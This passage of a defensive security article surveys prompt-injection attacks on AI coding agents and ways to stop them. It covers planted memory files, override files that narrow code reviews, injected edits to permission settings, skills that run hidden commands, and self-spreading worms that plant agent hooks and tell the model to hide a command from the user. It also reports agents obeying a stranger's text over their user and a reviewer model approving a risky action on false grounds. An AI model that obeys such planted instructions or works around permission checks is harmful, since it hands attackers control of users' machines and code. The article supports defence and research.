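| Claude Code copies the style of a website | one download, and one program for the whole session | to use a skill that came with the site's files | everything the user's account could do |

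Li and colleagues published videos of all five attacks but no success rates, so it's unclear how often they would work.

### Influence over the agent's tools

An attacker may be able to influence which tools the agent uses and with what settings. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a security expert wanted to understand one feature of an unfamiliar repository. Before starting the agent, he read the memory files in the top folder and a few other obvious places. The attacker had put another one deep in a folder that looked like build output. Gemini CLI loaded it at launch, and the model followed its instruction to save a note that would apply to all projects. The note took effect in the same session and remained after the repository was gone.

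The harness's own memory tool wrote the note, without any program escaping the sandbox. The text already had a trusted role when Gemini CLI loaded it, so the tool call mainly extended the attacker's reach to other projects. Li and colleagues don't describe any harm from the note in a later project, but an attacker could use an instruction that loads in every project for almost any purpose.

A stricter harness would have asked the user before loading the nested file. It could also have asked before saving a note for all projects, which would have helped even if the file had loaded.

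### Corrupted judgments

The Codex demonstration uses a web server written in C. Its maintainer has Codex review every pull request, and a later step in the workflow merges any that Codex classifies as correct. The project's AGENTS.md requires the full test suite and forbids passing data from web requests to a command shell. An outsider submits a diagnostics feature that passes request data to a shell, and puts it in a new folder for third-party code. The pull request also contains an override file that replaces AGENTS.md, excludes the new folder from review and limits the tests to a core set. Codex followed these limits, found nothing wrong and approved the change.

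The workflow's own prompt stayed the same, so a maintainer who checked it would have found no sign of the attack. Nothing harmful ran during the review either. But once the maintainer deployed the server, anyone who could reach the diagnostics feature would be able to run commands on the server.

A harness that took its review instructions from the main branch would have stopped this attack at the first step. Leaving the merge to a person would also have helped, since the override file was visible among the changes. The attack is effective because its instructions sound reasonable. Projects often exclude third-party code from review, and a model has little reason to treat such a rule as hostile when it is presented as a project instruction.

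### Changed permissions

In the Cline demonstration, the model printed an injection, which the harness mistook for requests to write two files. One was a memory file that named two of the attacker's accounts as security experts whose pull requests needed no review. The other was Cline's settings file, which was changed so that Cline approved commands automatically.

The memory file could corrupt later reviews. The new settings were only preparation for a second attack that would run commands. Li and colleagues describe this second attack but don't appear to have carried it out.

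The model had recognized the injection and was doing what the user had asked, so better training against injections wouldn't have helped here. Cline misread the quoted text, and it also let a general permission to edit files cover its own settings. If it had asked the user separately before editing those settings, the attacker would have had only the memory file.

The commit-message demonstration also ends with a change of settings, but takes more steps. A maintainer merges a pull request with harmless code. The part of one commit message that GitHub hides by default looks like a rule from CLAUDE.md about the header that JavaScript files should have. The maintainer later asks Claude Code to fix formatting problems. Claude Code has the message in its system prompt, so it adds the header to a file. The header includes a comment in the form that Aider, running in the background, treats as a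 request from its user. Aider then edits Claude Code's project settings so that some shell commands no longer need approval.

Claude Code's protection of its own settings didn't prevent the change, because Aider made it. The attack's instruction also fit the task well, since a user who asked for formatting fixes won't be surprised by a new header.

This is probably the least practical of the five attacks, because the victim has to use both products and turn on an optional feature in one of them. The attack also has to work on two models, and the attacker still needs a way to get a harmful command run afterwards. Keeping commit messages out of the system prompt would have removed the attack's starting point. Claude Code could also have asked the user to confirm the new permission before applying it.

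### Code execution on the user's machine

In the website demonstration, an artist with no programming experience asks Claude Code for a personal site like one she has found. The agent finds that the site offers its source files as an archive. She approves the download after checking that it comes from the address she gave. The agent keeps needing Node, a program that runs JavaScript, so she approves it for the whole session.

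Claude Code unpacks the archive in a temporary folder. When it reads a file there, the harness loads the name and description of a skill for customizing the template. The model decides the skill suits the task and uses it, and the harness runs a command from the skill's body with all the permissions of the artist's account. The artist gets the website she wanted and sees no sign that anything else happened.

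Li and colleagues say that the hidden command used only programs the artist had approved, but it also had to download a file, and it is unclear whether her approvals covered that. The only approval they describe as lasting for the session is the one for Node. If she had approved only a single earlier download, Claude Code should have asked again.

A harness could have stopped the attack by refusing to load skills from an unpacked archive or to run commands inside skills the user hadn't installed. It could also have approved particular commands instead of everything a program can do.

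The attacker may not have needed the skill. Claude Code was already using Node to run the template's tests, so harmful code in those tests could have run under the same approval. The skill still gives the attacker an advantage because its command runs before the model can inspect it, whereas the model might have read the tests first.

### Denial of service

Li and colleagues list denial of service among the consequences of their attacks, but none of their five demonstrations shows it. The closest thing in their preprint is the loading rules that let an outsider hide a user's skills, for instance by creating an empty folder in Kimi CLI. Without those skills, an agent may do a job badly or not at all. The delegation attacks by He and colleagues are more direct evidence, since they also achieved the objectives that involved deleting or disrupting things on the machine.

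Malware authors can also disable an AI scanner with text that has no trusted role. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes a worm (a self-spreading program) whose code sits next to a comment asking for help with weapons of mass destruction. The comment has no effect when the program runs, but it may make a model that is checking the file for malware refuse to continue. A security team that treats the refusal as a clean result will let the worm through.

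### What a higher role adds

An attacker can get code execution from an ordinary prompt injection too. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, written for 0DIN, Mozilla's program for finding security flaws in AI products. They asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. It installed the project's requirements and tried to use the program, which stopped and displayed an error message with an instruction to run a setup command first. Claude Code ran the command, and the setup script then fetched and ran a further command from an internet record that the attacker controlled. This gave the attacker remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

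The attack didn't require any of the text to change role. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that the setup instructions were in the project's README, which an agent normally reads as a tool result. The error message was also the output of a command. Neither conflicted with the user's request. Hierarchy training can't simply teach the model to ignore setup instructions, because an agent that refused to follow them would be no use for setting up a project.

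Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contained no malicious code. The final command was indeed never in the repository, but the setup script plainly ran whatever it fetched, and a careful reader could have objected to that. They don't report a success rate, which model they used, or which commands the user had approved in advance. The demonstration still shows that code execution alone isn't evidence of context privilege escalation.

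A higher role should matter more when an outsider's text contradicts other instructions. The override file in the Codex demonstration contradicted the project's security rules, and a tool result with the same content would have had to override those rules from a lower role. The text in Hall and Engelbrecht's attack didn't contradict any instructions, so a higher role should have mattered less there.

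An attacker who hides the harm may have less need for a higher role. Hall and Engelbrecht hid the harmful command and succeeded without a change of role, whereas He and colleagues' ordinary injections, which used readable code, had failed in Claude Code and Codex. The AI Now Institute also reports getting code execution through prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex, with models that included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two used in those failed attempts. The user only had to ask the agent to assess an open-source library's code. If the attacker's text stayed in tool results in the AI Now Institute's attack, the resistance that He and colleagues measured depended heavily on how visible the harm was.

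Li and colleagues' demonstrations can't measure how much the text's role contributes to an attack, because none of them repeats the attack with the same text in a tool result. The Codex demonstration comes closest, but its comparison removes the override file. This is good evidence that the file caused the approval, but it doesn't separate the effect of the file's role from the effect of its instructions or of the missing AGENTS.md.

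Some of what the attacker gained had little to do with roles. Correct role labels wouldn't have kept Gemini CLI's saved note from reaching every project, and they wouldn't have affected Hall and Engelbrecht's attack.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Counts of real incidents can easily include laboratory demonstrations. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes the Mozilla demonstration, which attacked nobody outside the research team.

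Real attackers put text in trusted places in 2026. No incident reported so far includes the full chain described in the two preprints, in which an agent copies an outsider's text from a tool result to a more trusted place, where it then causes harm.

In late February 2026, an automated account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public repositories. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) reports that the account ran code in at least four of them (the article elsewhere says six), mostly through ordinary flaws in automated workflows. The attack most similar to the Codex demonstration failed. In that attack, the account submitted a pull request that replaced a project's CLAUDE.md, and the review workflow loaded the new version as the project's instructions. These told the agent to alter the README, commit the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the attack and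 refused, and it refused again when a second pull request presented similar instructions as review guidelines.

Sharma points out that the workflow's tool limits added a second layer of protection, because the agent couldn't edit files or commit changes. But the agent could still comment on pull requests, so only the model's refusal prevented the false approval. The bot's instructions were also much more conspicuous than those in the Codex demonstration, which asked only for a narrower review, so the refusals don't show how Claude would have responded to a file with subtler instructions.

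Another incident affected the makers of Cline, who used Claude Code to sort incoming issue reports. From December 21, 2025, to February 9, 2026, their workflow copied each report's title into the agent's prompt, beside the maintainers' own instructions, so anyone with a GitHub account could write part of the prompt. The agent also had permission to run commands. By the standard that a stranger's text warrants the tool role at most, the workflow had a message-role escalation built in.

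In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan, the researcher who found the flaw, reports testing it on a copy of the repository, where Claude ran the planted command every time. He also worked out how an attacker could then reach Cline's publishing credentials through files that its automated workflows shared. Cline removed the workflow after he published his findings, but it deleted the wrong credential when it tried to revoke the exposed one. On February 17, someone used the exposed credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw.

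The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports that this version reached roughly 4,000 developer systems in eight hours, and attributes the release to an injected issue title. adnanthekhan found signs that somebody had tampered with the shared files in late January and early February, but wrote that it was unclear whether they had got in through the issue workflow. The injection is the most likely cause of the well-documented unauthorized release, but it has not been confirmed.

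Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in several public repositories. In one, an issue presented as a feature request led an AI bot to add a hidden script to a documentation page. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the script could have stolen visitors' login sessions. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test the attack.

In its own laboratory, Microsoft also found that an injected instruction could expose a secret key in Anthropic's version of Claude Code for GitHub workflows. The software protected keys from commands that the agent ran, but not from the agent's file-reading tool. The model's guard against revealing keys didn't help much, because the researchers presented the request as a compliance review and had the model leave off the recognizable start of the key. Anthropic blocked the attack in version 2.1.128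 in May 2026.

The largest campaigns used text in files that coding agents load automatically, but they didn't need an agent to put it there. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm that used stolen GitHub credentials to add such files to every repository it could reach, including 73 of Microsoft's. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a hook ran the worm when the user started a session. In Cursor, another coding tool, a rule file contained an instruction for the model to run it. Tenable found that a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, searched the user's home directory for agents' settings and added its hook there too. Some of the text it added for the model included an instruction not to mention the command to the user.

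Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* calls this the first real supply-chain attack designed to persist through coding-agent sessions. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports another wave using the same method on August 4, which began when someone took over the account behind a family of JavaScript packages.

These worms are good evidence that attackers value files a harness loads automatically. They are much weaker evidence about message roles, because a hook runs whether or not the model trusts any text. Fogel considers the hooks reliable and the instructions to the model less so, partly because Claude may report suspicious text to the user instead of acting on it.

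## How can a harness keep text at its proper level of trust?

The direct remedy for context privilege escalation is to record where text came from, keep that record with the text as it moves, and never give the text a more trusted role than its least trusted origin. If a piece of text c draws on the origins o₁ to oₙ, the harness applies this limit every time it builds a context:

role(c) ≤ min(role(o₁), …, role(oₙ))

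Here, an origin's role depends on how much its author should be trusted. Text written by a stranger counts as tool text, whether it arrives in a web page, a commit message or a downloaded CLAUDE.md.

Recording where text came from isn't enough to prevent escalation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that escalation can happen when provenance is lost, but also when the source is known and the system still gives the text a role it shouldn't have. Claude Code, for example, puts Git data in the system prompt even though the data's source is known.

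Scope needs a less strict rule, because a note that disappeared when the session ended would be useless. The harness can let the text persist in the project where it arrived, as long as the text keeps its low-privilege role.

### One web page, from download to standing rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page about faster tests. The agent saves the summary and, the next day, passes it to a subagent that is speeding up the project's tests.

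| Step | Role in a typical harness | Role under the rule | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the page | tool | tool | the page's address and the date |
| The model writes a summary | assistant | tool | the page and the user's request |
| The harness loads the saved summary the next day | user or system | tool | the same, plus the session that saved it |
| The agent passes the summary to a subagent | user | tool | the same, plus the agent that passed it on |
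| The user approves one sentence as a project rule | user | user | the exact sentence, the project and the approval |

The summary draws on the user's request and the page, and the page is the less trusted of the two. A text's role depends on what went into it, not on how it reads, so if the model turned a hostile command into a polite statement of fact, the statement would still be tool text.

To delegate the work, the harness has to split the task. It can send the subagent the user's own wish for faster tests as a user message and the summary as tool text. Anthropic's format makes this awkward because a tool result has to follow a tool call. The harness could solve this by giving the subagent a tool that fetches the summary, much as Qwen Code makes its agent fetch the text of a goal.

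If the page had contained a request to run a script, the subagent would now see that request as tool output. It might still run the script, since the delegation experiments don't show how much of their success came from the role rather than from the subagent's fresh context.

The protection in the last row adds work for the user. In most harnesses, a user can turn a summary into a standing instruction just by saying "save that for next time." Under the rule, the harness would have to show the user the exact sentence and the file it will go into, then wait for approval. This is easy enough for one sentence but a lot of work for forty. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that frequent confirmation prompts tire users and give attackers an opportunity to deceive them. Approvals can also accumulate. The survey describes how a series of promotions,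 each reasonable by itself, can gradually widen what a piece of text is allowed to govern. A harness should therefore ask rarely, for one sentence and one project at a time, and list the approvals so that the user can revoke them.

The rule is hardest to apply to the model, because its output may draw on anything in its context and nobody can reliably trace which parts it used. The safe assumption is that everything the model writes after reading an untrusted page has the page's label. Costa and colleagues adopt this assumption and concede that it may be too strict. One untrusted web page lowers the trust level of all the work that follows, a drawback shared with Biba's integrity model. Most of the research on information-flow control for agents is an attempt to get the protection without this drawback.

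### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, combines the labels when data are combined, and checks them before an action with consequences. The simplest version has two labels for integrity, trusted and untrusted, and two for confidentiality, public and secret. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the same two integrity labels, but its confidentiality labels are sets of permitted readers. Ordinary code checks the labels, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

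Wu and colleagues' f-secure (2024), an early design for language-model agents, separates a planner, which chooses the steps, from an executor, which carries them out, and keeps untrusted results away from the planner. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that f-secure doesn't check the values that go into each tool call. An attacker who can't add a payment to the plan might still supply the account number for a payment the user asked for.

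CaMeL (2025) also checks those values. It builds on a two-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose the user wants the agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A privileged model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and summarizes them. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks the values against a policy before each tool call. A hostile sentence in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a second recipient, because the program was finished before any model read the notes.

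FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, stays closer to an ordinary agent loop. If a tool result is less trusted than the context so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. For instance, to send three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model has to choose the tool and the recipient but doesn't need to read the emails. If it needs information from them, it can query an isolated model that answers in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker one bit of influence, which a policy may accept even if it would reject free text.

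With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a test that simulates office, Slack, travel and banking tasks. Using GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner, and using OpenAI's o1, 16% more. Turning off the policy checks let practical attacks through, so the security came from the checks and not from hiding the data.

Other tests have found much larger drawbacks. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the *When Context Gets Root* team) retested CaMeL in *AttriGuard*, and Girrens and Wang tested their own system, SPA. The two SPA rows show the same design with its flow checks off and on.

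| Defense and test | Successful attacks with protection | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, AgentDojo with several linked requests | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

CaMeL was also slow. With Gemini, a task under attack took 165 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for the unprotected agent.

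Coding agents would probably lose more than these figures suggest. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks whose steps can be fixed in advance from tasks whose steps depend on what the tools return. Fixing a failing test is the second kind, because the planner has to read the error to choose which file to open. Once it reads the error, the planner takes on the error's label.

### Memory and delegation

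A defense that covers tool calls within one task can still let untrusted text gain trust in a later task. SPA is designed to prevent this. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user has an agent fetch an invoice on Monday and asks it to pay that invoice on Tuesday. The invoice contains a hostile instruction and the attacker's account number. SPA stores the invoice with its original label and, on Tuesday, shows the planner only a description of what it has stored. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and SPA rejects the plan if it would let untrusted data control a more trusted action.

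The design preserved most of the usefulness of memory. When a later request needed a stored result that was available, SPA retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with the flow checks on, compared with 95.4% with them off. Most of the lost tasks failed instead because they required an action to depend on outside data, as many ordinary jobs do. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent has to take the account number from the invoice. Labels can't make a stranger's number trustworthy, so somebody has to confirm it.

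Two other papers deal only with memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a firewall that requires a source's level of authority to be preserved when text is written to memory and when it is retrieved. The firewall targets text from which a summary has already removed any sign of an injection, because ordinary filters do worst on such text. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tested a simpler measure, separating memories by role, and found that it reduced attacks but did not eliminate them. Separation therefore also needs a check on what the agent does afterwards.

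Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that delegation can defeat protections that work well for a single agent. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An orchestrating agent got the details from a database agent, had them summarized, and passed the summary to a notification agent. A hostile instruction in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the orchestrator put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

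This is message-role escalation from tool to user, in a system where every agent obeyed its own rules. The policies were empty in this test. A policy on who may receive private data might have stopped the email, but it wouldn't have restored the missing provenance. Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue that, under a mild assumption about what users may ask for, any system of this kind fails to protect its overall plan if it has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data.

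Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. The child agent's planner reads the parent's trusted instructions from one, while values from untrusted data go through the other, which the planner can't see. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap between the last two figures suggests that attacks in that test seldom crossed from one agent to another as the demonstration did, but an attacker who knew about the boundary between agents would target it. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, but by less with more capable models.

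| Defense | Text stored for later requests | Descriptions of tools | Delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | not covered | trusted | not covered |
| FIDES | labels what tools write, but tested on separate tasks | trusted | not covered |
| SPA | covered | hidden from the planner in an optional mode | not covered |
| Multi-CaMeL | not covered | trusted | covered |

The column on descriptions matters most for context privilege escalation. FIDES assumes that system messages, user messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, and CaMeL also trusts the tool descriptions it plans from. A coding harness that put a stranger's skill description in the system prompt would therefore give these defenses hostile text already labeled as trusted. SPA's optional mode avoids this for tools. Its planner decides what kinds of tool it needs from the user's request alone, and the software then matches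 them to installed tools. The matching often failed, which limited how much the agent could do.

A coding harness couldn't use any of the four as is, because it would first have to label its own sources by author. It could still borrow parts that don't require a plan written in advance, such as labels that stay attached to stored text and a separate channel for delegated data.

*Conflux* (2026) applies the least-trusted-origin idea to actions instead of text. It counts an action as an escalation if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for it. The approach assumes that a store records every influence, and its result does not yet cover delegation. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes FlowSeal, a lighter system that tracks influence at the level of tool calls. FlowSeal should be easier to add to an existing agent, but text that a harness loads by itself doesn't pass through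 a tool call.

### Changes to the harness itself

A vendor can make several changes that are simpler than building these systems. The first is to load less text automatically. Li and colleagues confirmed an average of 23.5 context sources per harness, ranging from 15 to 41. The best sources to remove are those that outsiders can write and the model can easily look up, such as commit messages and lists of file names. Users would lose far more if the harness stopped loading AGENTS.md.

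Write protection would close many escalation routes at once. The harness could refuse any write to a memory file, skill folder or configuration file unless the user confirmed it, and apply the same check to its built-in memory tool. The protected files would need to include everything the harness reads and the settings of other agents on the machine. Cline, for example, also reads a rule file that belongs to Windsurf, another coding product, and in Li and colleagues' demonstration an injected issue report got Cline to write false security guidelines to that file. Users who want an agent to manage its own notes will find the confirmations irritating, so a vendor might let the agent write freely to notes that load only as tool text.

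Clearer boundaries between segments, such as randomized tags, should come next, although the model may still ignore them. Spotlighting, for example, marks or encodes untrusted text to show the model where it came from. In tests by He, Zhu and colleagues, the average attack success rate went from 16.9% without any defense to 18.3% with spotlighting on Gemini, and from 15.5% to 14.1% on Llama. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text lowered Llama's rate to 7.5% but hardly helped Gemini. A boundary is most useful when code enforces it, as would happen if Cline accepted tool calls only in the provider's structured format.

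When the harness reviews an outside contribution, it should load the main memory file, override files, skills, hooks and settings from the project's main branch. Maintainers would then have to merge any change to the instructions before it takes effect, which is a reasonable delay for files that govern every later review.

Li and colleagues also propose that vendors publish a context manifest, modeled on the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The manifest would document each source, its role and scope, and the rules for loading it. An entry for Claude Code's Git data could record that the harness reads the five latest commit messages at launch and puts them in the system role. The entry should also list who can write to the source, in this case anyone whose commits the project has accepted. The proposal doesn't include this field, but readers need it to tell a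 dangerous source from a harmless one.

A manifest would take little work to produce, though it wouldn't stop an attack. Outsiders can't reliably compile a complete one themselves. Even with the source code, CORA missed some sources in both of the harnesses that Li and colleagues checked by hand. A manifest for each version would also settle disagreements such as the one over the role of GEMINI.md. Users would still need to see what the harness has loaded in their own session, because a list of possible sources doesn't show them when a downloaded library has supplied one.

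### A second model that approves actions

Some harnesses already use a second model to check whether the user wanted each risky action. He et al. tested this in the three harnesses that offer it. The reviewer blocked every ordinary injection, including one that had worked in Qwen Code without review, but did little against relabeled text. The table gives the success rate per attempt for the delegation attack and for the subagent definition with concealed harmful code.

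| Harness | Delegation, no reviewer | Delegation, with reviewer | Concealed definition, no reviewer | Concealed definition, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 31.7% | 37.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% |
| Codex | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Qwen Code | 61.7% | 59.1% | 65.0% | 61.9% |

When a subagent in Codex tried to start the attacker's server, the reviewer rated the action as high risk but approved it on the mistaken grounds that the user had explicitly asked for it.

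Codex's reviewer did better against the concealed definition, where it could read the newly inserted code and follow what it called. It also cut the explicit version of that attack from seven objectives to one. A reviewer that inspects code therefore seems more useful than one that mainly reads the conversation, at least until the harness gives the reviewer reliable provenance. The simplest improvement would be to show the reviewer only the words the user typed as evidence of what the user wants. Claude Code already hides the text of scheduled tasks from its reviewer, and Codex hides the text of goals, but He and colleagues tested both features with the reviewer off.

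### Asking what caused a tool call

He, Zhu and colleagues propose AttriGuard, a defense that tries to determine whether the user's request or a tool result prompted a tool call. Before each call, it reruns the same step with the tool results rewritten to weaken any instructions in them. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text contains a request to send the report. If the agent still proposes the call, AttriGuard attributes it to the user's request and allows it. If the agent no longer proposes the call, the tool result probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks it. If the agent proposes the same tool with different details, another model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.

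AttriGuard stopped all four kinds of fixed attack on AgentDojo. With Gemini, the agent completed 67.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 57.6% without a defense. The filtering probably didn't cause this gain, and with Llama the completion rate fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. Tasks took about three times as long as without a defense, but far less time than with CaMeL.

Fixed attacks are a weak test because models may have been trained on similar ones. For a harder test, He, Zhu and colleagues gave an automated attacker a description of each defense and showed it what the defense had blocked. The attacker could make up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases.

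| Defense | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a trained filter | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor, a model that removes injections | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON, a detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% |
| Meta SecAlign, training against injections | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 9.8% |

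AttriGuard's rates amount to four and six cases out of 61. Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't increase its rate with Gemini, while MELON's rose to 90.2%. This is good evidence that attacks are harder to adapt to AttriGuard than to the filters, but its own designers ran the test, and the attacker might do better with a strategy they didn't think of.

All the successful attacks tried to get the agent to visit a certain website. The attacker only had to hint that the site had more information to make the visit look like a sensible part of the user's task. This weakness matters more for coding agents than the 7% rate suggests. In the Mozilla demonstration, the harmful step was a setup command for a project the user wanted to install, so it too could have passed as part of the task. He, Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has trouble with code, where facts and instructions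 are hard to separate, and with requests such as "complete the to-do list in this file", where the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in the file.

Context privilege escalation creates another problem for this method, because AttriGuard weakens only tool results and treats the user's message as the standard for what is legitimate. If a harness has already placed the attacker's request in a user message, the rerun doesn't weaken it and the harmful call survives. Hierarchy training also depends on correct roles, and so would finer priority levels, which current models already have trouble following. These defenses can supplement accurate labels but not replace them.

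### What the vendors have changed

Li and colleagues reported their attacks to all 12 vendors or maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the threats. Li and colleagues don't describe the changes, so a user can't tell from the preprint whether, for example, Gemini CLI still loads a nested GEMINI.md or still lets its memory tool write outside the sandbox.

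The version numbers help only a little. Li and colleagues tested Codex 0.120.0 and an early build of Gemini CLI 0.39.0, while He and colleagues tested later versions, Codex 0.138.0 and Gemini CLI 0.50.0, and delegation still achieved every objective. A newer version is therefore not necessarily safe, but this result doesn't show that the fixes failed, because delegation is a different route and the fixes may have come after these versions.

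Li and colleagues are discussing three further measures with the vendors: using fewer sources, filtering out malicious instructions and making context assembly more transparent. Removing a source stops any attack through it, however the attack is worded. Filtering is the least promising of the three, because polite or factual wording already gets past most detectors, and an adaptive attacker can keep rewording a message until it passes.

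### Who is responsible for a trusted folder?

Vendors and researchers disagree about how much of this is the vendor's responsibility. In a related case, Anthropic has argued that a user who chooses to trust a folder is responsible for that decision.

The argument is strong. A project's folder contains programs as well as instructions, and a user who lets an agent build and test the project has already agreed to run its code. The vendor can't know which of the project's contributors the user trusts, and if a product asked about every file, its users would soon get into the habit of clicking yes. Someone has to decide whether a repository is safe to work in, and the user at least knows where it came from.

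Researchers reply that users can't see what they are agreeing to. According to Li and colleagues, users may not know which content a harness can load, when it will load it, or what role and scope it will get. The security expert in their Gemini CLI demonstration took about as much care as anyone could reasonably expect of a user. He read the memory files in the obvious places before he started, but still missed the one that mattered.

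Anthropic's position seems right for files that were in the folder when the user accepted it, if the user could have found them. It is much weaker for text that arrives later, such as a library the agent downloads or a pull request from a stranger, because the user decided before that text existed. It is weakest when the effects reach outside the folder, because a user who trusts one project in order to run its tests hasn't agreed to let its authors write instructions for every other project. A fair division of responsibility would leave the choice of folder to the user and require the vendor to show what the folder loads, ask again when that changes, and keep the effects inside the folder.

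### Practical steps

Users can reduce the risk without waiting for better products. The most effective step is probably to open unfamiliar repositories in a container or virtual machine that has no access to the real home directory, because the agent then can't reach the user-wide memory file or the settings of other agents. Some further habits help:

- Before launch, search the whole repository, including its subfolders, for the memory files, skills and settings that the harness reads. A look at the top folder isn't enough.
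- Keep the user-wide memory and settings files under version control. After a session with untrusted material, compare them with the last version.
- Approve single commands, not whole programs such as Node.
- Read the full text of a task before approving its delegation, if the product shows it, and check the list of scheduled tasks from time to time.
- Avoid running two agents with write access to the same project, since either may be able to change the other's settings.
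- After a suspected injection, delete the notes, skills, goals and schedules that the agent created during and after that session.

Maintainers of shared projects have more to protect, because a line they merge can reach everyone who works on the project:

- Treat memory files, override files, skills, hooks and agent settings as code, and require a maintainer's approval for any change to them. The same goes for every file that a memory file imports.
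- Run automated reviews with instructions from the main branch, and give the reviewing agent no secrets and no power to merge.
- Pass issue titles and descriptions to an agent as tool results, and never copy them into its prompt.
- Expand and read the whole of each commit message. Squashing a contribution into a single commit lets the maintainer replace the outsider's messages with a new one.
- Test the project's instructions in each harness that the team uses, and again after major updates, because the same file may have a different role in each.
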